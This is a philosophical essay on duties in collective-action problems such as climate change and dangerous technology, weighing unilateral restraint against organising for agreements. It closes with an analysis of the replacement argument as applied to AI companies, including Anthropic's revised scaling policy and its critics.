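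Kahn thinks cutting back alone is a worse precaution than working for an agreement, because it protects the pasture only if nearly everyone does it. But a critical mass of herders can set up an agreement and then enforce it. Without an agreement, even willing herders may not know how far to cut back. For example, those with large families might claim more animals, and those who could earn money in other ways might deserve fewer.

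The comparison with fireworks also limits what Kahn's argument can excuse. Ordinary precautions make a display safer, but a failed campaign for an agreement does not improve the pasture. Organisers who cannot make a display reasonably safe should cancel it, unless cancelling would make them lose something as important as what they put at risk. Herders who would otherwise go hungry have that excuse, but someone who drives for fun does not, and a profitable company would have to show that it did. Kahn accepts that people probably must avoid contributing to a serious harm if each contribution makes it worse, avoiding it takes little sacrifice, and there is no important reason to contribute. Marion Hourdequin, in a reply to Johnson, argues that every user has a duty to cut back as well as to organise, and Kahn allows that there may be such a duty.

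### Forming a group that can act

If no single herder can save the pasture, and the herders together are not an organisation that could decide to save it, it is unclear who has a duty to do so. Stephanie Collins addresses this problem in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). She argues that only moral agents can have duties to act, and only duties they are able to fulfil, so a crowd has none because it is not an agent. In her view, each member of the crowd instead has a duty to take steps towards forming a collective, a group with enough structure to make decisions, which then has the duty to act. Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, combines this idea with her own view that people who are likely to contribute to structural injustice in future must take precautions now, including collectivising.

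According to Gendreau's (2020) review of *Group Duties*, Collins has since refined her account to distinguish combinations, coalitions and collectives, of which only collectives have both shared goals and a shared procedure for making decisions. By that test, several companies that all want a treaty are at most a coalition. For climate change and dangerous technology, though, some of the necessary collectives already exist. A state can tax petrol or license a laboratory, so most people's duty would be to press their own state to act. States have yet to form a group in which they can hold one another to a limit.

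A duty to act together can break down if each person makes her part conditional on the other's. Schwenkenbecher (2019), in *Collective Moral Obligations*, imagines two hikers who find a third trapped under a tree that neither can lift alone. Each may reason that she must help if the other does. Then both may wait indefinitely, or both may walk away, each excused by the other's departure. Collins and Robert Goodin try to avoid this with more complex conditional duties. Schwenkenbecher thinks people in such cases usually start from the best thing they could do together and then work out their own part in it. A hiker who reasons this way shows that she is willing to lift and tries to persuade the other, rather than treating his reluctance as fixed.

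Two companies that each wait for the other to endorse a binding rule are in much the same position as the hikers. The first to endorse it risks little, because a company gives up far less by endorsing a rule for everyone than by stopping alone.

### Promoting, mimicking and helping directly

In a post for the University of Edinburgh about her book *Climate Change and the Moral Agent*, Elizabeth Cripps asks what one person owes when people should have organised but have not. She considers three kinds of duty. Mimicking duties require a person to do what a fair and effective scheme would have required, such as cutting her emissions. Promotional duties require her to try to bring about collective action. Direct duties require her to help the victims or reduce the harm herself.

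Cripps puts promotional duties before direct duties because a scheme that covers most emitters can prevent far more warming than scattered individual cuts, achieve cuts more cheaply, and make people who now do nothing carry part of the burden. She still sees a use for individual cuts as a supplement, since many people would think a campaigner who made none was a hypocrite. But when the two duties conflict, the promotional one takes priority, so a campaigner should presumably fly to a summit to protest if that would really help.

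Cripps associates mimicking with Murphy's compliance condition. But Murphy limits only the size of the sacrifice, so a person who spent her whole fair share on campaigning would do all he requires, provided that this did the most good. Cripps disagrees with him in thinking that campaigning may sometimes take more than that share.

*Individual Climate Justice Duties* (Cripps 2020) brings all three kinds under one aim. A person should act with other motivated people to promote progress on climate change, as far as she can without unreasonable sacrifice. She has to work out how the efforts of different groups fit together and where her own skills and influence would help most. She should also allow for the mistakes other volunteers are likely to make, and change course when the facts change.

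In Cripps's illustration, twenty people on the mainland want to rescue fifty from an island before a storm. One big boat is the best option in most weather, but in some conditions only small boats will work. If someone suited by her skills to repairing the big boat sees that nearly everyone is already heading there, she may do more good by getting ready to crew a small one.

### How much effort, and for how long

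Johnson treats the duty to organise as what Kant called an imperfect duty, one that does not specify how much time or effort a person must spend on it. Kahn gives no figure either, but would weigh how serious and likely the harm is against the burden of the effort and its chance of success. She expects the amount to vary from person to person, so a parent with young children may owe less time than someone without them.

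As a provisional limit, Cripps suggests that nobody has to accept serious interference with a central human interest, even for a short time. This would excuse a person from breaking a leg for the cause, or from leaving her young children for several weeks, but not from giving up expensive coffee. Cripps leaves open whether the climate emergency might justify the kind of sacrifice countries have expected in wartime. She also agrees with Karnein that other people's failures can change what a person has to do without raising the limit on what she has to give up.

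For many people, a more useful benchmark for how much work they owe is what they would give up under the agreement they want. The commuter's car saves her an hour a day, or about 220 hours over a working year. If a fair agreement would require her to give up those hours, signing a petition is hardly enough to do her part. She might owe less than 220 hours of campaigning, since she may be less suited to campaigning than to riding a bus, but a few minutes a year is plainly too little.

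How long the duty lasts depends on the reason for it. If campaigning is a precaution, as Kahn argues, a person must keep campaigning for as long as she contributes to the danger, just as the organisers of a fireworks display must repeat their safety checks for each display. If the reason is justice or the common good, she must campaign for as long as an agreement is needed and possible, even if she has stopped driving. She does not have to succeed, because nobody controls what other people decide.

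Johnson thinks that once an effective agreement is in force, a person must keep to it even if doing so is burdensome and she suspects that some people are cheating. By "effective" he means having rules, monitoring, penalties and a way to amend them. The accord that technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 provides for audits but has no legal force. A company that accepted Johnson's argument would therefore have to keep working for a stronger agreement.

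### Is the duty too convenient?

A duty to work for a collective agreement seems too easy to satisfy if it lets people continue the risky activity in the meantime. A driver could vote for a carbon tax that she expects to fail, then drive home with a clear conscience. A company could call for regulation while building the dangerous product as fast as it can, and the call may even improve its reputation.

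Johnson thinks restraining oneself alone is more comfortable than organising. People who cut their own emissions decide for themselves how much is enough, and nobody badgers them to do more. People who organise have to deal with strangers and with requests for more time and money, and may make no progress even after years. He is right about people who really organise, but a large company can pay staff to issue statements, which costs it much less than stopping the risky activity.

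The duty is harder to satisfy if the effort has to be sincere. Hobbes asked for an "unfeigned and constant endeavour". Sincerity at least rules out obstruction, and Johnson says that firms which actively oppose agreements that would "level the playing field" deserve condemnation. A company fails in this duty if it asks for rules in public while its lobbyists weaken them in private. Sincerity also requires readiness to comply. A firm that campaigns for a limit, but borrows so much that it could survive only by exceeding the limit, has made itself unable to keep the agreement it says it wants. Johnson notes that preparing early is risky, because firms that spend money in expectation of a law usually cannot recover it if others defeat the law.

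Johnson allows that people may also have to cut their own use to convince others that they mean what they say. Cripps reports Holly Lawford-Smith's argument that such a cut shows willingness to accept regulation only if it involves a sacrifice. She adds that neighbours are more likely to copy a change that looks easy and pleasant. So a campaigner who takes the bus should perhaps mention how long it takes when lobbying a minister, but not when encouraging neighbours to do the same.

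This answers much of the objection, but it makes the reason for restraint depend on whether others notice. On this view, a driver whose trips nobody noticed would have no reason to give them up. But if her driving endangers people, she does have a reason, because a secret trip endangers them as much as a public one.

### One voice among millions

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong defends a Sunday drive for pleasure partly by arguing that it makes no difference to the climate, yet he also tells people to press their governments to act. But one letter to a government seems as negligible as one drive. In *On individual and shared obligations*, Björnsson calls this the problem of individual incapability because, with few exceptions, nothing one person does can significantly affect whether a problem of this size gets solved.

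In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini thinks justice permits a person to do nothing if so many others will fail to do their part that the person's fair share of reform would foreseeably be pointless. This conclusion is troubling for Rawls because it makes the duty to build just institutions weakest where they are most needed. Valentini thinks a duty of beneficence remains, but it is less stringent, and the people who would benefit have no standing to demand that anyone perform it.

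Johnson replies that organising avoids the worst problem with restraint by one person, because nobody can use up the results of a campaign the way they can eat the grass someone else has saved. This helps to explain why an attempt to organise need not end in a second tragedy of the commons, but it doesn't show that one more campaigner matters. People can still leave the work to others, as he admits, and opponents can campaign too.

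A better reply appeals to small chances of large effects. Suppose one letter has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping a government into passing a law that would prevent ten million tonnes of emissions. On average the letter prevents ten tonnes, as much as keeping a car that emits two tonnes a year off the road for five years. Kahn and Cripps both mention this kind of reasoning, which Shelly Kagan has developed. Cripps also describes Julia Nefsky's alternative, on which a person can help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. On this view, a person has a reason to contribute if success depends partly on how many people contribute and it is not yet clear whether enough will. Nefsky does not claim that this reason always amounts to a duty.

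Björnsson argues that people can share an obligation to solve a problem even when they are not organised, because each of them is a moral agent who can care about the problem as much as morality demands.

These replies all apply outside politics too. Emissions involve small chances and uncertain totals just as letters do, and Kahn accepts that some of her replies may also support a duty to cut back alone. Johnson therefore can't excuse the driver on the ground that one car is negligible and then insist that she write the letter. He can still argue that she could achieve more through politics, because giving up her car prevents at most that car's emissions, while a successful campaign changes what millions of people emit.

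How much more scope she has depends on who she is. Cripps points out that a president, a pope or the head of a large company can often achieve more than other people at the same personal cost, and Kahn notes that one user's proposal can matter a great deal when there are only a few users. An ordinary commuter may reasonably doubt that her letter will count. The executives who signed the White House accord could not plausibly claim the same doubt, because they had the president's attention and only a handful of serious competitors.

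## The case for holding back without waiting for others

Marion Hourdequin agrees with Johnson that people ought to work for a collective solution to climate change, but she reaches a different conclusion about driving. She argued in 2010 that people with this duty ought to cut their own emissions too, because a person of integrity lives by her political commitments. Other philosophers have based a duty of unilateral restraint on some actors' power to make others follow, or on the danger of waiting for institutions that will come too late. These arguments differ in whom they apply to and how much they require.

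### Integrity

Hourdequin holds that a person has integrity if she has made certain commitments central to who she is and has fitted them together so that they don't conflict. Hedberg (2018) turns this idea into an explicit argument in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*.

1. Everyone has a prima facie obligation, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh, to work toward a collective political solution to climate change.
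2. Everyone ought to live with integrity.
3. Anyone with both of these duties also has a prima facie obligation to cut their own emissions, unless they already do all that we could reasonably expect of them about climate change.
4. So everyone has a prima facie obligation to cut their own emissions, with the same exception.

Philosophers define integrity in at least six ways, so Hedberg relies on three features that he thinks any definition must include. A person's conduct has to match her convictions, she has to keep those convictions under pressure, and she has to act on them. The argument's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on whether a single flight harms anybody.

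Hedberg compares the careless climate activist to a plantation owner who calls for the abolition of slavery while keeping slaves. But a slave owner who defended slavery would be no better, because both men wrong the people they enslave, and the inconsistency adds little to that wrong. A closer comparison might be a rich man who campaigns for higher taxes on the rich but pays only what the law requires. Few people would call him a hypocrite, because he wants a rule for everyone in his position and never said that paying extra by himself would fix the budget. Johnson's driver could defend herself in the same way.

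Hedberg partly anticipates this. He argues that an atheist who wants to stop climate change can keep her integrity without praying for a solution, since she doesn't believe prayer would help. He concludes that the integrity argument works only if cutting one's own emissions helps the cause, and he thinks it does, by making political action more effective.

Yet he also admires the old woman in an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. She speaks out against the Nazis' laws although her neighbours think her a silly eccentric and she has no hope of influencing them. If integrity explains what is admirable about her protest, it can't depend on effects alone. Perhaps the difference is that the old woman is refusing to go along with a wrong, whereas an atheist who prayed would express nothing she believes. That difference would help Hedberg only if flying were itself a way of taking part in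 a wrong, and he wanted an argument that didn't need to settle whether it is.

### A campaigner who flies every month

Suppose a woman who campaigns for a carbon tax takes twelve return flights a year. Four are to speak at hearings and rallies, three are to see her parents, and five are for weekends by the sea. Hedberg would allow the first four if they help to bring about much larger cuts in emissions, just as he allows Al Gore to tour the country to raise awareness of climate change. The visits to her parents serve something else she values, and he would accept a compromise, such as two trips instead of three. The weekends are the hardest to defend. In his view, emissions are clearly impermissible if they are unnecessary and promote nothing that matters much to the person. He also thinks that someone who settles every conflict in favour of flying isn't really committed to cutting emissions.

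He does not require her to stop all at once. She should try to cut back a little more than she does now, and keep cutting until going further would compromise her other commitments. One trouble with this rule is that it starts from her present habits, so someone who flies forty times a year could satisfy it for now by flying thirty-eight times.

If integrity does require something of her, the tax she campaigns for is a better measure of how much. A carbon tax makes people pay for the damage their flights do, but still lets them fly. If she wants a tax of $100 a tonne and each flight emits a tonne, she could take only the flights she would still take if they cost $100 more, and give away $100 for each. This would hold her to the rule she wants for everyone, and would cost her at most $1,200 a year.

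A campaigner might prefer to pay for offsets, which are projects that cut emissions elsewhere or remove carbon dioxide from the air. The philosopher John Broome argues that people can meet their climate duty entirely through offsets, and estimates that an average American could offset a lifetime's emissions for about $12,000. Collins, in *Climate Obligations and Social Norms*, replies that offsets are this cheap only because few people buy them. If everyone did, the inexpensive projects, such as supplying efficient cooking stoves, would soon run out. That should worry a campaigner more than most people, because she wants something everyone could do.

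Suppose the campaigner has a neighbour who flies just as often but has never cared about the climate. His conduct is consistent with his convictions, and the campaigner could make hers consistent by giving up the campaign instead of her weekend flights. Hedberg can answer that both ought to be committed to a solution, because his first premise applies to everybody. But then the objection to the neighbour's flying rests on that premise, and the appeal to integrity adds nothing until the neighbour accepts it.

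Hedberg admits that the argument will persuade only people who already have the political commitment. He cites research that classed just 16 percent of Americans in 2012 as "Alarmed", meaning that they considered climate change urgent and consistently tried to act on it. Many more approve of green habits. In an earlier survey, 76 percent said it was important to walk or cycle instead of driving, though only 15 percent of those people did so often or always.

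For this larger group, he reverses the argument. He says integrity requires people who already think they should cut unnecessary emissions to also support a political solution. He expects this version to do more good because he thinks political action matters more than personal cuts.

### Restraint as a signal

Hourdequin also argues that restraint can show others that a person is sincere. When a politician calls for emissions cuts but lives lavishly, people wonder whether she means it, and a modest life would reassure them. Hourdequin also objects that Johnson treats the herders as purely self-interested. She draws on the Confucian view that people are formed by their relationships. If that is right, what one herder does may change what the others want and what they expect of each other.

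The ten-actor assurance game illustrates how much a signal could achieve. In that game, an actor does better by holding back only if the chance that all nine others will hold back is above 30 percent. Suppose each actor thinks that every other actor is 85 percent likely to hold back, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine do so is 23 percent, so everyone goes ahead. Now suppose one of the ten gives up the activity publicly and for good. Each remaining actor is then uncertain about only eight others, and the chance that all eight hold back is 27 percent, which is still too low. But if her example also leads the remaining actors to think one another 90 percent likely to hold back, the chance rises to 43 percent, and each of them does better by holding back.

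In a large group, a signal works mainly by changing what people expect of everyone else. In a group of two, it is enough for one member to stop irrevocably, because the other then prefers to stop as well.

In the prisoner's dilemma, no signal will persuade actors who consider only their own payoffs to hold back. Hourdequin answers that people don't have to think that way. Commons problems are much easier to solve among people who are inclined to cooperate and who trust others to reciprocate, so she thinks we need moral norms that encourage restraint and ought to follow them ourselves. Her argument depends heavily on how many people would reciprocate, which is an empirical question.

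Collins also thinks that individuals should try to change norms. She follows the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri in distinguishing a custom, such as carrying an umbrella when it rains, from a social norm, which people follow because of what others will think of them or do to them if they don't. A quiet donation or an unnoticed cut in emissions doesn't change norms. Collins would rather people promoted norms against fossil fuels than norms about individual emissions. The campaigner might therefore achieve more by objecting when her employer invests in a coal mine than by staying at home without telling anyone.

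In 2003 Johnson denied that anyone has a duty to cut back alone, but in his reply to Hourdequin, *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), he agrees that people are obliged to reduce their own emissions. In his view they owe limited cuts, not cuts to a level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. These cuts should serve their primary duty, which is to organise and embrace schemes under which everyone cuts and the environmental benefits are proportionate to the sacrifices. He offered to agree with Hourdequin on these terms if she recognised that duties in a tragedy of the commons are fundamentally different from duties to avoid acts harmful in themselves.

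In her rejoinder, Hourdequin confirmed that she and Johnson agree on some obligation to cut one's own emissions, but they still disagreed about what such cuts can achieve. Johnson worries that attention to personal restraint will draw effort away from collective agreements, whereas Hourdequin thinks restraint can make those agreements easier to reach. On Johnson's terms, the campaigner should give up as many flights as it takes to help her cause, which may be none if nobody pays attention to how she travels. Hourdequin wants people generally to expect restraint of themselves and of one another, which leaves less room for such calculations.

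### A duty to lead

In *Face Reality?* (2011), Henry Shue describes a standoff in which poorer countries refuse to cut emissions unless richer ones help them, and richer ones refuse to help until poorer ones act. He wants a well-placed country to go first and argue about fairness afterwards.

Steel, Cripps and colleagues (2024), in *Unilateral Action on Climate Change and the Moral Obligation to Take Leadership*, agree with Shue but think he has not explained why others would follow. A country that asks another to cut emissions first has not promised to follow. A good example may do little where cutting emissions is expensive, or where climate policy has become associated with one political side. Steve Vanderheiden, another philosopher who calls for leadership, proposes a treaty in which each country promises to cut if enough others sign. Steel and colleagues object that the failure to reach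 a broad treaty is what made leadership necessary.

On their account, an actor is obliged to lead to the extent that it can take an action that meets three conditions. The action must reduce greenhouse gas emissions or increase the amount that forests and other sinks absorb. There must be a plausible mechanism by which it would get enough others to follow that a climate catastrophe becomes less likely. And it must not cause severe economic, social or environmental harm. An actor with several such options needs to take only one, but it should keep checking whether a better one has appeared.

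The account applies to individuals, organisations and governments, but the strongest duties fall on those with the most influence. The United States can cut emissions far more than Tuvalu can. If China, the United States and the European Union all banned the sale of new petrol and diesel cars after 2035, carmakers everywhere would have little choice but to change what they make. Norway's decision to phase out such sales by 2025 could not have that effect. Wealthy countries can also more easily afford the change, and Steel and colleagues think these countries should help pay for renewable energy in poorer ones.

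The commuter who takes the bus easily meets the first and third conditions but barely meets the second. She may have a duty to take it anyway, but Steel and colleagues would not call that leadership. In *Radically Non-Ideal Climate Politics and the Obligation to at Least Vote Green*, Maltais (2013) observes that duties to cut one's own emissions seem hard to justify before large-scale collective action, because one person's emissions have almost no effect. According to Steel and colleagues, he still thinks that economically powerful states must act first, even if they end up doing more than their fair share.

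Steel and colleagues argue that one country's emissions cuts can encourage others to cut too, mostly through technology. As more countries buy solar panels, manufacturers learn to make them cheaper and better, so the next country has less reason to refuse. Solar electricity has become more than 10,000 times cheaper since the mid-1950s. Governments can also copy a law that has worked elsewhere, which is easier than designing a new one and less likely to fail. Some economists have built models in which one country's cuts encourage others to emit more. Steel and colleagues reply that these models assume each country's costs depend only on its own decisions, which is false if one country's purchases make solar panels cheaper for everyone.

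When holding back first requires little sacrifice and others are likely to follow, its good consequences are reason enough to do it. When it requires a large sacrifice and nobody knows whether others will follow, one can appeal instead to a precautionary principle that says an actor should take a step that might prevent a catastrophe if the step is not too harmful. This principle requires much less evidence, perhaps too little, since one can imagine people imitating almost any sacrifice. Requiring that enough others follow to make a catastrophe less likely rules out many of these imagined cases, but someone still has to judge which ways of influencing others are plausible.

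They test their conditions on Bay du Nord, a deep-sea oil project off Newfoundland that Canada's environment minister approved in April 2022. People expected it to bring in about 3.5 billion Canadian dollars and to release roughly 400 million tonnes of carbon over its lifetime, mostly when customers burned the oil. They conclude that the government arguably had an obligation to refuse. Refusing would have reduced the supply of oil, made investors more wary of similar projects, and set a precedent for counting emissions from burning oil as well as from extracting it. Canada has one of the world's ten largest economies and could have managed without the money, whereas a poorer oil exporter such as Guyana would have a better excuse for approving such a project.

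Only part of this argument carries over to a firm that builds dangerous technology. When a country buys solar panels, it makes them cheaper for its neighbours, but a firm that delays a product doesn't make it easier for its rivals to delay theirs. The firm would come closer to leading if it developed and published a good safety test, because other firms could then use the test without paying to develop it.

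### Restraint until institutions arrive

Kahn argued in 2014 that herders should mainly work for an agreement, and she left open whether they must also cut back in the meantime. In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization* (2023), she argues that they sometimes must. She judges moral rules by whether anyone could reasonably reject them in favour of a better set, on the realistic assumption that most people will follow the rules but some will not. Institutions can take years to build, and a morality that required people only to build them would leave others exposed to harm until then. Those others could reasonably reject such a morality, which rules it out under Kahn's test.

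Her duty of restraint applies when many people's acts are likely to combine to cause serious harm in the near future and a collective solution is unlikely to arrive in time. The harm must still be avoidable, and refraining from that kind of act must be able to help prevent it. The duty exists alongside the duty to organise, and it ends once fair and effective institutions are in place. People must then follow the institutions' rules and make sure the institutions keep working.

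Kahn arrives at this duty by comparing three rules. The strictest would ban every kind of act that sometimes adds up to serious harm. It would prevent affluent people from ever renting in a working-class neighbourhood, because if too many do, they can price out the residents. She thinks people could reasonably reject a rule that took away so much freedom when a narrower one would do.

The most lenient rule, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, requires restraint only from the smallest group that could prevent the harm by acting differently. Kahn imagines a lake into which twenty people release chemical A, thirty release chemical B and forty release chemical C. Each chemical is harmless alone, but any mixture of all three produces a gas that kills six people. Under Parfit's rule, only the twenty who release A act wrongly. Kahn objects that nothing about their conduct sets them apart from the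 other seventy, and that a single violation among the twenty would be enough to kill the six.

Kahn prefers a rule adapted from Julia Nefsky, under which all ninety people must hold back as long as it is still open whether the gas will form. Suppose each person who has a duty to hold back does so with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, and everyone else releases their chemical. Parfit's rule then prevents the deaths 36 percent of the time and Kahn's 56 percent, because under her rule it is enough for any one of the three groups to comply completely. If an authority could raise compliance to 99 percent, Kahn's rule would prevent the deaths 98 percent of the time. How often restraint fails without such an authority helps to explain why Kahn regards it as a stopgap and still puts organising first.

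Unlike the limited cuts that Johnson accepts, interim restraint doesn't depend on an audience, but Kahn accepts that people are free to act if restraint can no longer help to prevent the harm. In the assurance game, this frees everyone else once a single actor has gone ahead. Anyone pessimistic enough about other people could also use it as an excuse to act. The excuse is hard to use for climate change, because Kahn describes warming as a series of thresholds, many of them unknown. Even someone who is sure that the world will cross the next threshold can still help to keep it from crossing later ones.

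### Sacrifice while others gain

Some of the sacrifices that unilateral restraint requires are smaller than people expect, although a common complaint is that it is too demanding. Hedberg gives the example of setting an air conditioner to 75 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 72, which is unpleasant for a few weeks and then saves money. Steel and colleagues excuse actors who would face severe costs. Kahn would exempt people with strong reasons to go ahead, provided that the exemptions don't become so common that the harm happens anyway. A ban on petrol cars in a city centre, for example, might exempt disabled drivers. She also considers a looser rule that would require restraint most of the time and let people decide when to make an exception.

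Augustin Fragnière has tried to find a more principled limit on what climate duties can demand by distinguishing concentrated harm from spread-out harm. Hickey (2021) replies in *The Demandingness of Individual Climate Duties* that Fragnière's arguments don't establish his conclusion even if his assumptions are granted. Without such a limit, people have to weigh what they would give up by holding back against the danger they would be adding to, and Kahn's exemptions are at least a reasonable start.

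The complaint of unfairness is harder to answer, because an actor who stops alone makes herself worse off and benefits those who refuse to join her. In the ten-actor prisoner's dilemma, she drops from −7 to −9, while the other nine each rise to −6.

Kahn can reply that her rule treats all ten alike, and that the nine who carry on cause the unfairness by breaking it. This is true, but it will not console the one who refrains, and Kahn concedes that restraint can mean significant sacrifices with no assurance that enough others will do the same.

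The complaint is much weaker when the activity also endangers people who take no part in it. Suppose each actor who goes ahead also imposes a loss of 1 on each of ninety bystanders. An actor who holds back alone still loses 2, but she now spares the bystanders a total loss of 90, in addition to the 9 she spares the other nine actors. She has as much reason as before to resent those nine, but the bystanders have done nothing to her, and she can't justify endangering them by pointing to what the other actors are getting away with. Climate change and dangerous technology both threaten many such bystanders.

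A later agreement can also reduce or increase the unfairness. Imagine two countries that each emit 100 units a year. One cuts to 80 on its own while the other waits. If a treaty then requires every country to cut by 25 percent from its current level, the first must cut to 60 and the second only to 75. If the treaty instead measures the cuts from a year before either country acted, both must reach 75, and the first has already made 20 of the 25 units of cuts it needs. Countries that want others to act early could therefore promise now that any future treaty will use an early base year.

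## The case for continuing because a less careful actor would take over

Holding back does little good if somebody else then does the same thing, and it may do harm if that person is more reckless. Philosophers often discuss this replacement argument through an example that Bernard Williams published in 1973 (reprinted in shortened form in the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he says the laboratory will otherwise hire another candidate, who has no scruples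 and would pursue the research with more zeal.

So if George takes the job, his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams denied that this settles the matter. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) identifies two of his objections to the view that only the total consequences of an act matter. The first is that this view holds George responsible for what the other chemist would do. The second is that it is incompatible with integrity, because George would have to abandon his deepest convictions whenever acting on them would have worse consequences overall.

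Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a paper he published in 1975, notes that a hired killer, a gas-chamber attendant or a police torturer could also use George's excuse, since someone will always be willing to do these jobs. Hardly anyone accepts "if I don't do it, someone else will" from them. Yet Glover thinks that anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he does, will find the excuse very hard to refute.

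Glover separates this argument from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice what any one bandit has taken, but the villagers all go hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, the same as in the first week. This is a good answer to a driver who calls her emissions negligible, but it doesn't answer George, because the weapons research will go ahead with or without him.

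For cases like George's, Glover considers the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses might find more useful research to do. His refusal might also make weapons work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he could campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he accepts and works as slowly as he can without being sacked, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, which Glover calls spirals. A small party that loses votes looks hopeless and so loses more. Similarly, each scientist who joins a weapons laboratory may make it easier for the next to join. Glover thinks these effects usually count strongly against the job, but admits they may not be enough if the scientist has no influence, a large family and no other prospects.

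### When continuing lowers the total risk

To test the replacement argument, we need to compare the total risk if the actor takes part with the total risk if it stops. Five quantities matter, and if the probabilities are small we can simply add them:

- R is the risk from everyone else's work, before counting any effect the actor has on them.
- O is the risk from the actor's own work.
- P is the extra risk from whoever replaces the actor if it stops.
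- A is the extra risk that arises because the actor's participation speeds up the whole field.
- S is the risk that the actor removes from other people's work through its safety research, example and political influence.

Total risk is R + O + A − S if the actor continues and R + P if it stops, so continuing lowers total risk only if O + A is less than P + S.

Suppose a company's own work adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and its replacement would add 3. Everyone else's work adds 20, and the company's safety research reduces that by 1. If the company doesn't speed anyone up, the total is 21 points when it takes part and 23 when it stops, so it should continue. But its products may push rivals to move faster and take less care.

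| Increase in everyone else's risk from acceleration | Total if the company takes part | Total if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 23 |
| 5 percent | 22 | 23 |
| 10 percent | 23 | 23 |
| 15 percent | 24 | 23 |

An increase of 15 percent is enough to reverse the conclusion, even though the company is still a third less dangerous than its replacement, because its care reduces only the risk from its own work while acceleration raises the risk from everyone's work. A company whose own work was perfectly safe would still do more harm than good if it raised everyone else's risk by more than 20 percent. Safety research can also affect the whole field, so a company that cut everyone else's risk by a fifth could justify a good deal of acceleration. Acceleration and safety research may each matter more than how careful the company is in its own laboratories.

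In George's case, the laboratory has one vacancy, and if he doesn't fill it, his rival will. A company that leaves the AI industry doesn't create a single vacancy for a rival to fill. Some of its customers, chips and researchers would go to competitors, but some researchers might do safety work elsewhere or leave the field. If the competitors were already building as fast as they could, its departure might change little. George would also slow the research by doing his job badly, or at least without enthusiasm, but an AI company that wants to influence its rivals has to be good at building AI.

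### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic uses a version of the replacement argument to explain why it no longer promises to pause alone. Its earlier safety policies committed it to stop development if its safeguards fell behind, but Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In the terms used above, P would be large and S would disappear. Anthropic claimed only that this situation was likely enough to prepare for, not that it had already arisen.

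Anthropic's policy allows it to defend a decision by what it calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that its own systems add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it has to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements do not include an estimate of how much Anthropic's own progress speeds up its rivals. This is a serious omission, because the risks from other companies aren't wholly unavoidable if Anthropic is helping to cause them.

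Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, defended the change in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity. He expects that a company that paused in the present political climate would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that falls behind may lose influence over the rules as well as the technology.

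Karnofsky also doubts that a company could meet the strictest safety standards and still compete. To protect its models from theft by the best-equipped states, for example, it would probably have to stop development for years or slow it so much that the effect was similar. He prefers to aim for as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". This makes sense if partial precautions reduce risk substantially, but much less if a system that is nearly under control is almost as dangerous as an uncontrolled one. Karnofsky says explicitly that he doesn't see the problem as all-or-nothing.

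Amodei's "race to the top" argument depends more on S, the good that a careful company does by influencing others. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) presents Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. The company would show that a careful developer can succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety. Amodei describes one way this works in his later essay. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. Anthropic also publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt and reports on risk that can inform the public.

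There is some evidence for this influence. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic's original policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, though he is otherwise very critical of the revision. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But rivals that copy a leader's promises may also copy its retreat from them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic made later coordination between companies and governments harder by breaking promises people had relied on.

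### How much does the careful company speed things up?

Amodei admits a tension in his strategy, because a leading company can push others harder to raise their standards but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the "top", and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. He also points out that Amodei says the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. That makes it harder to justify staying at the front. Yet *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by Mowshowitz, lists complaints from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who attributes to Anthropic the comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

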